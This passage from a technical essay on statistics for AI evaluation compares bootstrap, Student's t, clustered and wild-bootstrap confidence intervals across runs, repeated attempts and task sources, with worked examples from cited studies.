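*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the IQM within single environments. With nine runs, the IQM drops the two best and the two worst and averages the middle five. A complete failure therefore enters the average only if at least three of the nine runs fail. This happens less than 1% of the time at a failure rate of 5%, and about a quarter of the time at 20%. The IQM is acceptable for describing a typical run, but not for estimating the mean over all runs, which was the original question.

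### The case for a hundred runs

Jordan and colleagues set a harder test because they wanted intervals good enough to rank eight algorithms. They counted a trial as a success only if all eight intervals contained their true values. Eight independent 95% intervals would all do so only 66% of the time. To compensate, they divided the 5% error allowance by 112, the number of algorithm-task pairs, so each interval had a nominal level of about 99.96%.

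Jordan and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and computed percentile bootstrap intervals. The number of runs needed for adequate coverage depended on how they weighted the tasks. With equal weights, it was between 50 and 100. Another scheme used weights chosen so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weighting suited it. It needed little more than ten runs, but only because its intervals were very wide. They conclude that researchers should not rely on the bootstrap for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs per pair.

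This number is partly due to the extreme confidence level. For normal scores on one task with ten runs, Student's multiplier at that level is about 5.4 and the normal multiplier is about 3.5, compared with 2.26 and 1.96 at 95%. Skewness also distorts the extreme tails more. Jordan and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples, of which only about two lie beyond each end of such an interval. Their results are strong evidence about ranking many algorithms at once with the percentile bootstrap, but they do not show that an ordinary 95% interval for one algorithm needs 100 runs.

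Even valid intervals were often too wide to identify the best algorithm. With 100 runs, the average width was 0.150 with equal weights and 0.183 with the other weighting scheme, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Separating the leading algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of runs. A method based on Student's t gave significantly wider intervals, partly because it combined the worst cases for each task. Jordan and colleagues therefore urge researchers to make weaker claims about rankings and to run more experiments on why an algorithm works.

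### Why the recommended numbers differ

Recommendations range from about 10 runs to 100, but much of the disagreement arises because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

| Study | Quantity | Standard | Runs needed for the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Overall score on 26 games | 95% interval covers the true value | About 10 per game |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mean score on one game | Same | At least 20 to 30, often more |
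| Patterson and colleagues | Mean score on one task, with 5% failures | Interval reflects the true spread | About 20 |
| Colas and colleagues, 2018 | Difference between two algorithms on one task | About 5% false positives | At least 20 |
| Colas and colleagues, 2019 | Same | Same | At least 50 |
| Jordan and colleagues | Eight overall scores on up to 14 tasks | All eight intervals cover at once | At least 100 |

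For a single task, the studies agree that five runs are too few for a percentile bootstrap and that the method becomes reasonable between 20 and 50 runs. With five or ten runs, Student's t works better than the bootstrap. If the task has rare failures, the number of runs needed depends mainly on the failure rate, and how well t performs on symmetric data is of little use in estimating that number.

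### Recent practice: hundreds of runs, or three

The main change since these studies is that fast simulators have made dozens of runs routine for small tasks. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses at least 50 runs and a normal interval, which at that sample size is only about 2% narrower than a t interval. *CRAX* trained every method 20 times on eight safety tasks. The margin of error averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, with small reductions after that. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 runs, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

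For language models, three runs are still common because training is expensive. *FAER* (2026) trained a model with three seeds and tested each version on the same 256 mathematics problems. It averages the three results for each problem and then bootstraps the 256 problems, rather than treating all 768 results as independent. The paper states that its intervals are conditional on the three seeds, so they do not account for how a fourth training run might differ.

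*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which presents a training method for language-model agents, uses a hierarchical bootstrap to try to account for uncertainty across seeds. The bootstrap draws three seeds with replacement, then draws test items within each chosen seed. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) applies the same idea at three levels: seeds, environments and episodes. Hierarchical resampling uses the right units, but it can't make up for having too few seeds.

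With three seeds, a bootstrap resample consists of the lowest score three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest score and, by the same reasoning, the 97.5th is the highest. For a symmetric distribution, the range of three scores contains the true mean 75% of the time. If two methods are equally good, an interval for their difference based on the seeds alone therefore has a 25% chance of excluding zero, which happens whenever all three differences have the same sign. Resampling the test items as well changes this somewhat, but does not add training runs.

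*How Much, Then Where* acknowledges that the coverage of its intervals is only approximate. All three intervals exclude zero, but the paper gives more weight to the fact that its method did better in all nine combinations of seed and environment. If the methods were equally good and the nine comparisons independent, all nine would favor the same method only 0.4% of the time. Three seeds allow only ten different resamples, but five allow 126, as *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classifying data with rare categories, points out. It also warns that coverage may differ from 95%.

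### Robot trials

Tests on physical robots usually run one trained control program, called a policy, many times. These trials are episodes in the sense used here, so adding more of them doesn't show how a newly trained policy would perform. Results are often pass/fail, and each trial takes time and supervision.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, runs ten episodes per task. It reports a 95% margin of error for one task of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and 19 points when it is near 90%. The second figure comes from the normal formula and would extend the interval to 109%. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about single tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, likewise reports that a margin of ten points requires about 100 real trials. It also describes a comparison with 20 trials per policy in which,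 despite an 18-point lead, there was more than a 10% chance that the lower-scoring policy was better.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead, which gives 60% to 98% for nine successes out of ten and 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. Each trial repeats the whole process of generating a training set-up with a language model and then training a policy, so the intervals cover variation between training runs, which most robot success rates leave out.

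Comparing policies takes even more trials. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent trials per policy at the usual 5% significance level. Recent work tries to reduce this number with sequential tests, which check the evidence as trials come in and stop early when it is strong enough, using thresholds that account for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* reports that one such test needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores that give credit for partial completion, which carry more information than pass or fail.

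*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Such methods use paired real and simulated trials to estimate and correct the simulator's error. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one version needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, but no fewer when they are unrelated.

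Independence can also fail within a robot run. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates factory robots that do one job after another without a reset, so a part dropped in one job can obstruct the next. Its confidence intervals must therefore treat each run as one observation or account for the dependence between jobs. The paper warns that the usual corrections for such dependence can be unreliable when there are few runs.

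## Several attempts at the same task

An evaluator with only 20 tasks can collect 100 scores by having the system attempt each task five times. Those scores contain less information about how the system would perform on new tasks than single attempts at 100 different tasks would. If one task is far too hard for the system, all five attempts at it will probably fail, and the last four failures add very little information to the first.

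### Variance between and within tasks

As before, let b be the variance between tasks in the system's expected score, and w the average variance between attempts at a single task. Averaging k attempts at a task divides w by k, but it has no effect on b, because a hard task is still hard at the fifth attempt. The average over N independently drawn tasks therefore has variance

(b + w/k) / N.

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance of single scores that lies between tasks:

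ρ = b / (b + w).

It is 1 if the system always gets the same result on a given task, and 0 if every task is equally hard for it. Write σ² for the total, b + w. Then b = ρσ² and w = (1 − ρ)σ², and the variance of the average becomes

[σ² / (Nk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance the mean would have if all Nk scores were independent. An evaluator who pools all the attempts and treats them as independent uses only this factor, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. With ρ = 0.6 and k = 5, that is √3.4, or about 1.84. The 100 scores then give only as much precision as about 29 independent ones, and a pooled 95% interval covers the mean over all similar tasks only about 71% of the time.

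The error grows with the number of attempts. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of multi-step research and reasoning, and found values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77. They still recommend a standard error formula that divides by the total number of attempts. With 64 attempts per question and those values of ρ, the formula gives a standard error 4.5 to 7 times too small for the mean over new questions.

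### Averaging the attempts at each task

The evaluator can fix this by averaging the attempts at each task and computing an ordinary t interval from the N task means, with N − 1 degrees of freedom. This doesn't require estimating ρ, because the task means already have the correct variance, b + w/k.

Suppose a system attempts 20 tasks five times each. It passes eight tasks all five times, three tasks four times, two tasks three times, two tasks twice, one task once, and four tasks never. That makes 63 passes out of 100, and the estimate of ρ is about 0.59. The pooled standard error is 0.048, which gives a normal interval of 53.5% to 72.5%. The 20 task means have a standard deviation of 0.401, so their average has a standard error of 0.090, and the t interval is 44.2% to 81.8%. Someone using the pooled interval would conclude that the system's pass rate is above 50%. The correct interval, based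 on the task means, doesn't support that conclusion because it includes 50%.

Averaging reduces 100 scores to 20, but when every task has the same number of attempts, it is mathematically equivalent to fitting a multilevel model, which uses all the scores at once and estimates both variances. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) shows this for experiments that take several recordings from each animal. McNabb and Murayama also found that multilevel models seemed to detect more true effects in earlier simulations because of a test that also produced too many false positives in small samples. Moderate variation in the number of recordings per animal had little effect, so a few missing attempts should not matter much in an AI evaluation.

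Task means are fractional scores even when each attempt is pass or fail, so the logit-t interval also suits task means. In the example, the interval runs from 43.2% to 79.2%.

If all 100 attempts pass, the evaluator needs a Wilson interval instead. Using 100 passes out of 100 would give a lower limit of 96.3%, but that would treat repeated attempts as new tasks. Counting each task once, as 20 passes out of 20, gives a more cautious lower limit of 83.9%.

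### The cluster bootstrap

The corresponding percentile bootstrap resamples whole tasks. Each resample consists of N tasks drawn with replacement, along with all k attempts at each. For a plain average, this is the same as applying the percentile bootstrap to the task means, so the interval has the method's usual narrowness for a sample size equal to the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, it is about 9% narrower than the t interval, however many attempts there are at each. In the example, it runs from about 45% to 80%.

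### The Indeed simulation

In July 2026 the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of five ways to bootstrap repeated attempts. The simulated model sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. Indeed used 100, 200 or 400 inputs (N) and from 1 to 5 attempts per input (k). For each combination it tried, it generated 2,000 datasets and drew 5,000 resamples from each. The target was the accuracy of a single attempt. The table gives the results for 200 inputs.

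| What each resample contains | Attempts per input | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with their only attempt | 1 | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Inputs, with one attempt drawn from each | 5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Inputs with all their attempts (cluster bootstrap) | 5 | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Inputs, with their attempts also resampled | 5 | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Inputs with the most common of their answers | 5 | 0.0% | 0.089 |

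Indeed also computed a normal interval from the input means. It had 94.7% coverage and an average width of 0.0594, against 0.0592 for the cluster bootstrap. Indeed considers the two methods about equally accurate. The t multiplier for 200 inputs is 1.972, so a t interval would have been less than 1% wider than the normal one.

Drawing a single attempt from each input fails because the resampled averages vary as much as an average of 200 scores, while the reported estimate is an average of 1,000. Resampling the attempts as well as the inputs counts some of the chance variation twice. The variance of the input means already includes w/k, and resampling the attempts adds another (k − 1)/k times that amount. With Indeed's settings, this should make the interval 31% too wide, which matches the simulation.

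The last method estimates the accuracy of a majority vote rather than of a single attempt. If every question has two possible answers and a model is right 70% of the time on each, the majority of three attempts is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. An interval around that figure suits a product that takes a vote before answering, but not one that answers once.

### Results with a higher correlation

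The inputs in Indeed's simulation barely differ in difficulty. Every input in a category has the same chance of success, and those chances range only from 62% to 77% across categories. As a result, ρ is only 0.025, and even the pooled interval would have had about 94% coverage at k = 5. The simulation is a good test of the four faulty or wasteful bootstraps, but it could not have shown the harm done by pooling.

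In data from 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. They also simulated 1,000 datasets modelled on each of three systems, again with 99 problems and five attempts at each.

| Interval | Coverage for the mean over new problems |
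|---|---|
| Pooled Wilson | 60% to 72% |
| Normal, from problem means | 92.7% to 94.9% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 93.5% to 94.8% |
| Bootstrap of problems and attempts | 94.9% to 95.6% |

Zhou and colleagues prefer the bootstrap that also resamples attempts, but Indeed found its intervals far too wide. The value of ρ explains the disagreement. When w is small, counting part of it twice widens the interval by at most 5% in these simulations, which roughly offsets the narrowness of the percentile method. The two errors cancel only by luck, so a t interval on the task means is a safer way to widen the interval.

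Both simulations had at least 99 tasks. *Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance with far fewer clusters, as the theory for small samples predicts. For 20 tasks, the t interval is the better default.

### Indeed's case for the bootstrap

For anyone who wants one method for everything, Indeed still recommends the bootstrap, mainly because the same program works when the metric changes. One example is Cohen's κ, which measures how far a model's labels agree with the correct ones beyond chance. A standard error formula for κ exists for one attempt per input, but Indeed knows of no clean extension to several. The cluster bootstrap needed no new derivation, and its coverage for κ was 93.9% with 100 inputs and 94.3% with 200. The BCa correction raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

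This is a good reason to bootstrap κ or a ratio of two averages. It is a weaker reason to bootstrap a mean score, because the t interval on task means uses the same formula for any number of attempts. Indeed also mentions skewed quantities such as cost and response time, where a second-order bootstrap can help if there are enough tasks.

### When the set of tasks is fixed

If the evaluator only wants the expected score on these particular tasks, the variance of the average is w/(Nk). In the example with 20 tasks, the estimate of w is 0.10, so the standard error is 0.032 and the interval is about 57% to 69%, which is narrower than the pooled interval.

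Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use Student's t for this purpose in a different way. They run the whole benchmark n times, record the average score from each run, and compute

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′),

where x̄ is the mean of the n averages, s is their standard deviation, and t has n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a prediction interval. It gives a range for the average that someone else would get from n′ further runs on the same questions. Blackwell and colleagues set n′ equal to n, which makes the interval √2 times as wide as the confidence interval for the expected score.

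One study tested six language models on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760. With temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words) at 0 and a fixed random seed, it rarely took more than three runs to get an interval less than one percentage point wide. That interval covers only the variation between runs on the same questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 83% on the smaller set, and an interval for its accuracy on new questions of the same kind would be roughly 15 points wide.

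A narrow fixed-set interval is useful for detecting a change in the system itself. When Blackwell and colleagues ran the 100 questions 90 times through each of two companies' services for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

With three runs, the method estimates s from only three numbers, so the t multiplier is large. Wang points out that the method ignores the disagreements between attempts at each question, which an evaluator can use to estimate w. In Wang's example of 100 questions with five attempts each, where every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the variance estimate based on the run averages has about 500 times the variance of the one based on these disagreements. Using the disagreements helps less when the system nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given question. Blackwell and colleagues also suggest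 adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, but this rule tends to stop the evaluation when the first few averages happen to be close together.

The question-level method also has imperfect coverage for the fixed set, at 91% to 95% in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues. A bootstrap that kept the problems fixed and resampled their attempts had coverage of only 86% to 91%, because it has the same denominator problem as resampling within small categories.

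Variation between runs can be large for agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software issues from the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on this fixed set with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

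Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, the questions are true-or-false, and the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The within-question variance w falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-question variance b rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one attempt per question, the estimate of the average score on new questions is no more precise than before, and repeated attempts can no longer improve it.

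### How many attempts to make

Miller uses the same even spread of difficulty, at the original temperature, to show how quickly the benefit of repeated attempts shrinks. Since b = 1/12 and w = 1/6, ρ is 1/3, and k attempts multiply the variance of the average by (1 + 2/k)/3. Two attempts reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. Unlimited attempts would reduce it by two thirds, so four attempts achieve three quarters of the possible reduction. Further attempts have little effect once w/k is much smaller than b.

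In general, k attempts multiply the standard error by √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], which can never fall below √ρ.

| Attempts per task | ρ = 0.025 (Indeed's simulation) | ρ = 0.33 (Miller's example) | ρ = 0.60 | ρ = 0.74 (median in Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
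| Unlimited | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Doubling the number of tasks multiplies the standard error by 0.71. If ρ is above 0.5, no number of extra attempts can match that.

When adding a task takes no extra resources, it is always best to attempt as many tasks as possible, once each. The variance is b/N + w/(Nk). If the total number of attempts, Nk, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, while the first shrinks as tasks are added. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 attempts and b five times as large as w, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10.

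But good tasks are often expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget makes

k = √[ (w/b) × (cost of a new task / cost of one attempt) ]

attempts per task. With ρ = 0.6, w/b is 2/3, so if a new task costs as much as 50 attempts, the best number is about six.

An evaluator who has used every available task can still vary other things, such as the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Its plan for a fixed budget uses every question before varying the wording. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget between tasks and repeats. On a set of programming problems,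 with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method's median interval was 30.6% narrower than that of uniform random sampling.

The value of ρ can differ greatly between systems on the same benchmark, especially when the score is a difference. When measuring how much step-by-step reasoning helped five small models on mathematics questions, Indeed found that five attempts per question, compared with one, more than halved the width of the interval for Qwen 3 8B but narrowed the interval for Gemma 3 12B by only 3%. To estimate ρ, Indeed suggests starting with three or five attempts. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three attempts at about 50 problems estimated ρ with an average error of about 0.1, which is usually accurate enough to decide whether more attempts are worthwhile.

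## Tasks that come from the same source

Many benchmarks also contain clusters of different tasks, such as questions about one passage, variants of one template, bugs from one code repository or jobs in one simulated environment. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts, but there are often far fewer sources than tasks. For example, all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories.

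### The clustered standard error

For each source, add up how far its items' scores lie from the overall average x̄, and call the total D. The clustered standard error is

√(ΣD²) / n,

where the sum runs over the sources and n is the number of items. Squaring D gives each item's own squared deviation, as in the ordinary standard error, plus the products of deviations for items that share a source. If those items tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

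Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four passages and gets 5, 4, 3 and 0 right. It gets 12 of 20 right overall, an average of three per passage, so the passage scores differ from the average by 2, 1, 0 and −3. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so the clustered standard error is √14/20, or 0.187. The ordinary standard error, which treats the 20 answers as independent, is 0.112.

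Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using real results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each math problem in ten languages. The last two columns below are calculated from the measured ratios and the average number of questions per source.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions | Approximate ρ |
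|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.09 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives about a third as much information about the average score. Miller therefore considers the Llama 3 report's reading comprehension intervals too narrow. All three benchmarks have at least 250 sources, so the choice between t and the bootstrap would hardly affect the corrected intervals.

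### The design effect

Shared sources multiply the variance of an average by the same factor as repeated attempts do, which is called the design effect. With m items from each source, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is now the share of score variance that lies between sources. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

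A small ρ can still matter when each source supplies many items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers safety tests that generate attack prompts from a few templates. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for 10 prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. Suppose a model resists all 250 prompts from ten such templates. The Wilson interval for its failure rate has an upper limit of 1.5% if the prompts are independent, and about 5% if the effective sample size of 74 is used instead of 250. The paper calls this substitution a rough approximation and recommends modeling the clustering directly. An evaluator can't estimate ρ from 250 identical results, so its value has to come from elsewhere.

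When sources differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish in using the average size for m. This works if the sizes are similar. If one repository supplies 55 tasks and nine others supply five each, the average size is 10. But the variance depends on the average weighted by size, Σm²/Σm, which is 32.5. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 4.2, not the 1.9 that the simple average gives.

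Evaluators can avoid estimating ρ by computing the clustered standard error directly. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance decisions, derives 5,180 questions from fewer than 120 rules. It reports a ρ of about 0.90, which would make the intervals six times as wide as if the questions were independent. But the intervals it computes from the scores for each rule are 3.2 times as wide, which implies a ρ of about 0.2. The larger figure may describe the reliability of a rule's average score rather than the correlation between single questions. The clustering still matters, because comparing the top two models rule by rule, instead of treating all questions as independent, raises the p-value from 0.15 to 0.51.

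In other cases the correction changes little. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by comparing their research proposals in 1,200 pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 sets of background papers. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling individual pairs, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### A hundred problems from ten templates

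Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of taking the same number of problems from fewer sources. The first test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in different names and numbers. Qiu took 20 problems from each of 250 templates, had a small mathematics model attempt every problem 64 times, and treated the average over all the problems as the true score.

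Qiu then drew 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems for each of four designs, with the same mix of difficulty levels and 16 attempts per problem. The table shows how much the average score varied and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the true score.

| Design | Standard deviation, percentage points | Coverage, assuming independence | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
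| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that assumed independence were about 13.5 points wide in every design. With ten templates, they extend only 0.73 standard deviations to each side, so they miss the true average about half the time.

About three quarters of the variance lay between templates (ρ = 0.74). With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 problems carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template, with the number of templates fixed, lowers the standard deviation of the average score by about 2%.

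A design effect of 7.66 should multiply the standard deviation by its square root, 2.77, but the standard deviation rose by a factor of 3.49. The difference arises because the first design uses 40% of all the templates in the pool, which makes the average vary less and raises coverage, as in Arawjo's tests on real benchmarks. The relevant factor for an evaluator who wants the mean over all similar problems is 2.77.

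### Why resampling a few sources understates the variance

The template bootstrap allows for the dependence between problems from the same template. But with G templates, its interval is too narrow for the same two reasons as a percentile bootstrap interval from G scores. It divides by G instead of G − 1 when estimating the variance, and it doesn't use the larger multiplier from the t distribution.

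Resampling separately within each difficulty level makes this worse. Qiu's smallest design has ten templates, with only three or four per level, so the bootstrap underestimates the variance by 30%. Coverage would then be about 86% if template averages were normally distributed, and Qiu measured 85%.

The second test used public results on SWE-bench Verified, where AI agents fix bugs in open-source software. For each of 129 submissions, Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks from one to eight repositories and compared their average score with the submission's score on all 500 tasks. The last column gives the coverage that a repository bootstrap would have if repositories were equally large and their average scores were independent and normally distributed.

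| Design | Measured coverage, repository bootstrap | Predicted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 91% | 89% |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 82% | 81% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 53% | 50% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0% | 0% |

With two repositories, a bootstrap resample contains the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each. The interval therefore runs from one repository's average to the other's. If these averages are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, the interval contains that distribution's mean only half the time. With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval is a single point.

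Ignoring the clusters did less harm here because the median ρ across submissions was only 0.034. Even with a single repository, the interval that assumed independence covered the true score 83% of the time. The cluster bootstrap is a poor choice when sources are few and ρ is small, even though it accounts for tasks sharing a source.

In *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, Flynn and Peters (2004) studied medical trials that assign whole groups of patients, called clusters, to a treatment. People often choose the bootstrap for patient costs because costs are skewed. But one common way of adapting it to clusters is valid only when there are many clusters, and many trials have too few.

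### A t multiplier based on the number of sources

The simplest correction uses Student's t multiplier with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of sources. It also multiplies the clustered standard error by √[G/(G − 1)], because the basic formula effectively divides by G instead of G − 1, the same problem the bootstrap has. When all sources are the same size, this gives the same interval as a t interval computed from the source averages. The interval also accounts for repeated attempts, since they are part of each source's average.

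For the four passages, the corrected standard error is 0.216 and the multiplier is 3.182, so the t interval extends 69 percentage points on each side of 60% and covers every possible pass rate. The cluster bootstrap gives about 20% to 90%, and the normal interval that assumes independence gives 38% to 82%. Four passages give very little information about performance on other passages, and only the t interval is wide enough to reflect that.

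Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked this correction for the design of *DMAIC-Bench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents stop or change course when a check shows that an industrial analysis would be invalid. Its 97 tasks come from 15 cases, and some of its results use only 12. In simulations based on the sizes and success rates of those cases, 95% intervals from the percentile bootstrap had 91% coverage with 12 cases and 92% with 15. A t interval with a clustered standard error had 93% to 95% coverage. If case averages were normally distributed, the bootstrap interval's narrowness alone would produce the same coverage as the bootstrap had in these simulations.

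The published conclusions did not depend on the choice between the bootstrap and Student's t, and none of the reported limits differed by more than three points. Expert reviewers estimated that agents, in their reports, acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the agents should have stopped or changed course. The bootstrap interval was 31% to 61%, and the t interval was 30% to 64%. The estimated share of these decisions that agents handled correctly was 19%, with a bootstrap interval of 8% to 30% and a t interval of 7% to 31%.

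More clusters are needed when several intervals must all be correct at once. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) estimated ten quantities from 40 clusters and required 95% simultaneous coverage. A bootstrap that gives each cluster a random normal weight achieved 90.6–93.5% coverage. Rescaling it with Student's t raised this to 93.8–95.2%.

The t correction assumes that the sources are independent and similar in size, and that they are numerous enough, or close enough to normal, for their averages to behave like normal scores. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that a well-known general proof for G − 1 degrees of freedom assumes clusters of equal size and dependence that fades within each cluster. The second assumption excludes the simplest model, in which everything in a cluster shares one random effect.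 Under that model, though, the t interval for a plain average over equally large sources is exact if the effects and the remaining noise are normal.

### CR2 standard errors for sources of unequal size

A large source pulls the overall average towards its own average, so its tasks look closer to the overall average than they should. CR2, a correction that Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey published in 2002, compensates for this. For a plain average, it divides each source's D² by 1 minus that source's share of all the tasks, then adds up the results. This doubles D² for a source with half the tasks and raises it by about 5% for a source with 5% of them.

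When all sources are the same size, CR2 gives the same standard error as a calculation from the source averages. With unequal sizes, it is unbiased if the scores within each source are uncorrelated and equally variable. Clustering is meant to handle correlated scores, which violate this condition, but CR2 usually improves on the basic formula even when the condition doesn't hold.

CR2 still needs a multiplier, which depends on the degrees of freedom. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) describes two ways of adjusting the degrees of freedom when sources are unequal. Bell and McCaffrey's version assumes uncorrelated errors, while a later one by Guido Imbens and Michal Kolesár estimates a common correlation among errors from the same source.

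MacKinnon and colleagues report that a related estimator, CR3, usually gives the most reliable tests, although it can be too cautious. CR3 recomputes the average with each source left out in turn and measures how much the results vary. The recomputed averages also show whether one source dominates. When one does, the usual t interval can be unreliable, according to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022).

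An evaluator could instead average the scores within each source and then average those results. This gives every source equal weight, so it estimates a different quantity when sources have different numbers of tasks. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the top model scored 77.4% with questions weighted equally and 75.9% with rules weighted equally.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every source in every resample and reverses the signs of some sources' deviations. For a mean, it tests one candidate value at a time:

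1. Subtract the candidate value from every score.
2. For each source, toss a coin. On heads, leave its deviations alone, and on tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add the candidate value back, and compute the distance between the new average and the candidate, divided by a new clustered standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. Reject the candidate if the same ratio for the real scores is larger, ignoring its sign, than at least 95% of the resampled ratios.

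The interval consists of the candidate values that are not rejected. Reversing all the items from a source together preserves the correlation between them, and recomputing the standard error each time accounts for the uncertainty in the standard error, as in the bootstrap-t.

For a plain average, the test is accurate if each source's total deviation from the true mean is equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount. An agent that does well on most repositories and fails completely on a few would violate this assumption.

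The method also requires at least six sources to produce a bounded 95% interval. With five sources, there are 32 patterns of signs, which form 16 pairs because reversing every sign in a pattern changes only the sign of the ratio. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/16, or 6.25%, so the test can never reject a candidate at the 5% level and the 95% interval is unbounded.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check on regressions. *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026) cites earlier proofs that the method can control false positives even with a small, fixed number of clusters, provided that each contains many observations. But *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* notes that very unequal clusters can make it unreliable.

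With about 20 clusters, the correction can noticeably change the p-value without changing the conclusion. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) groups its results by task, which gives 22 clusters. The wild cluster bootstrap raised the p-value of its main finding ninefold, from 0.0002 to 0.0018, but this is still far below 0.05.

### A hierarchical Bayesian model

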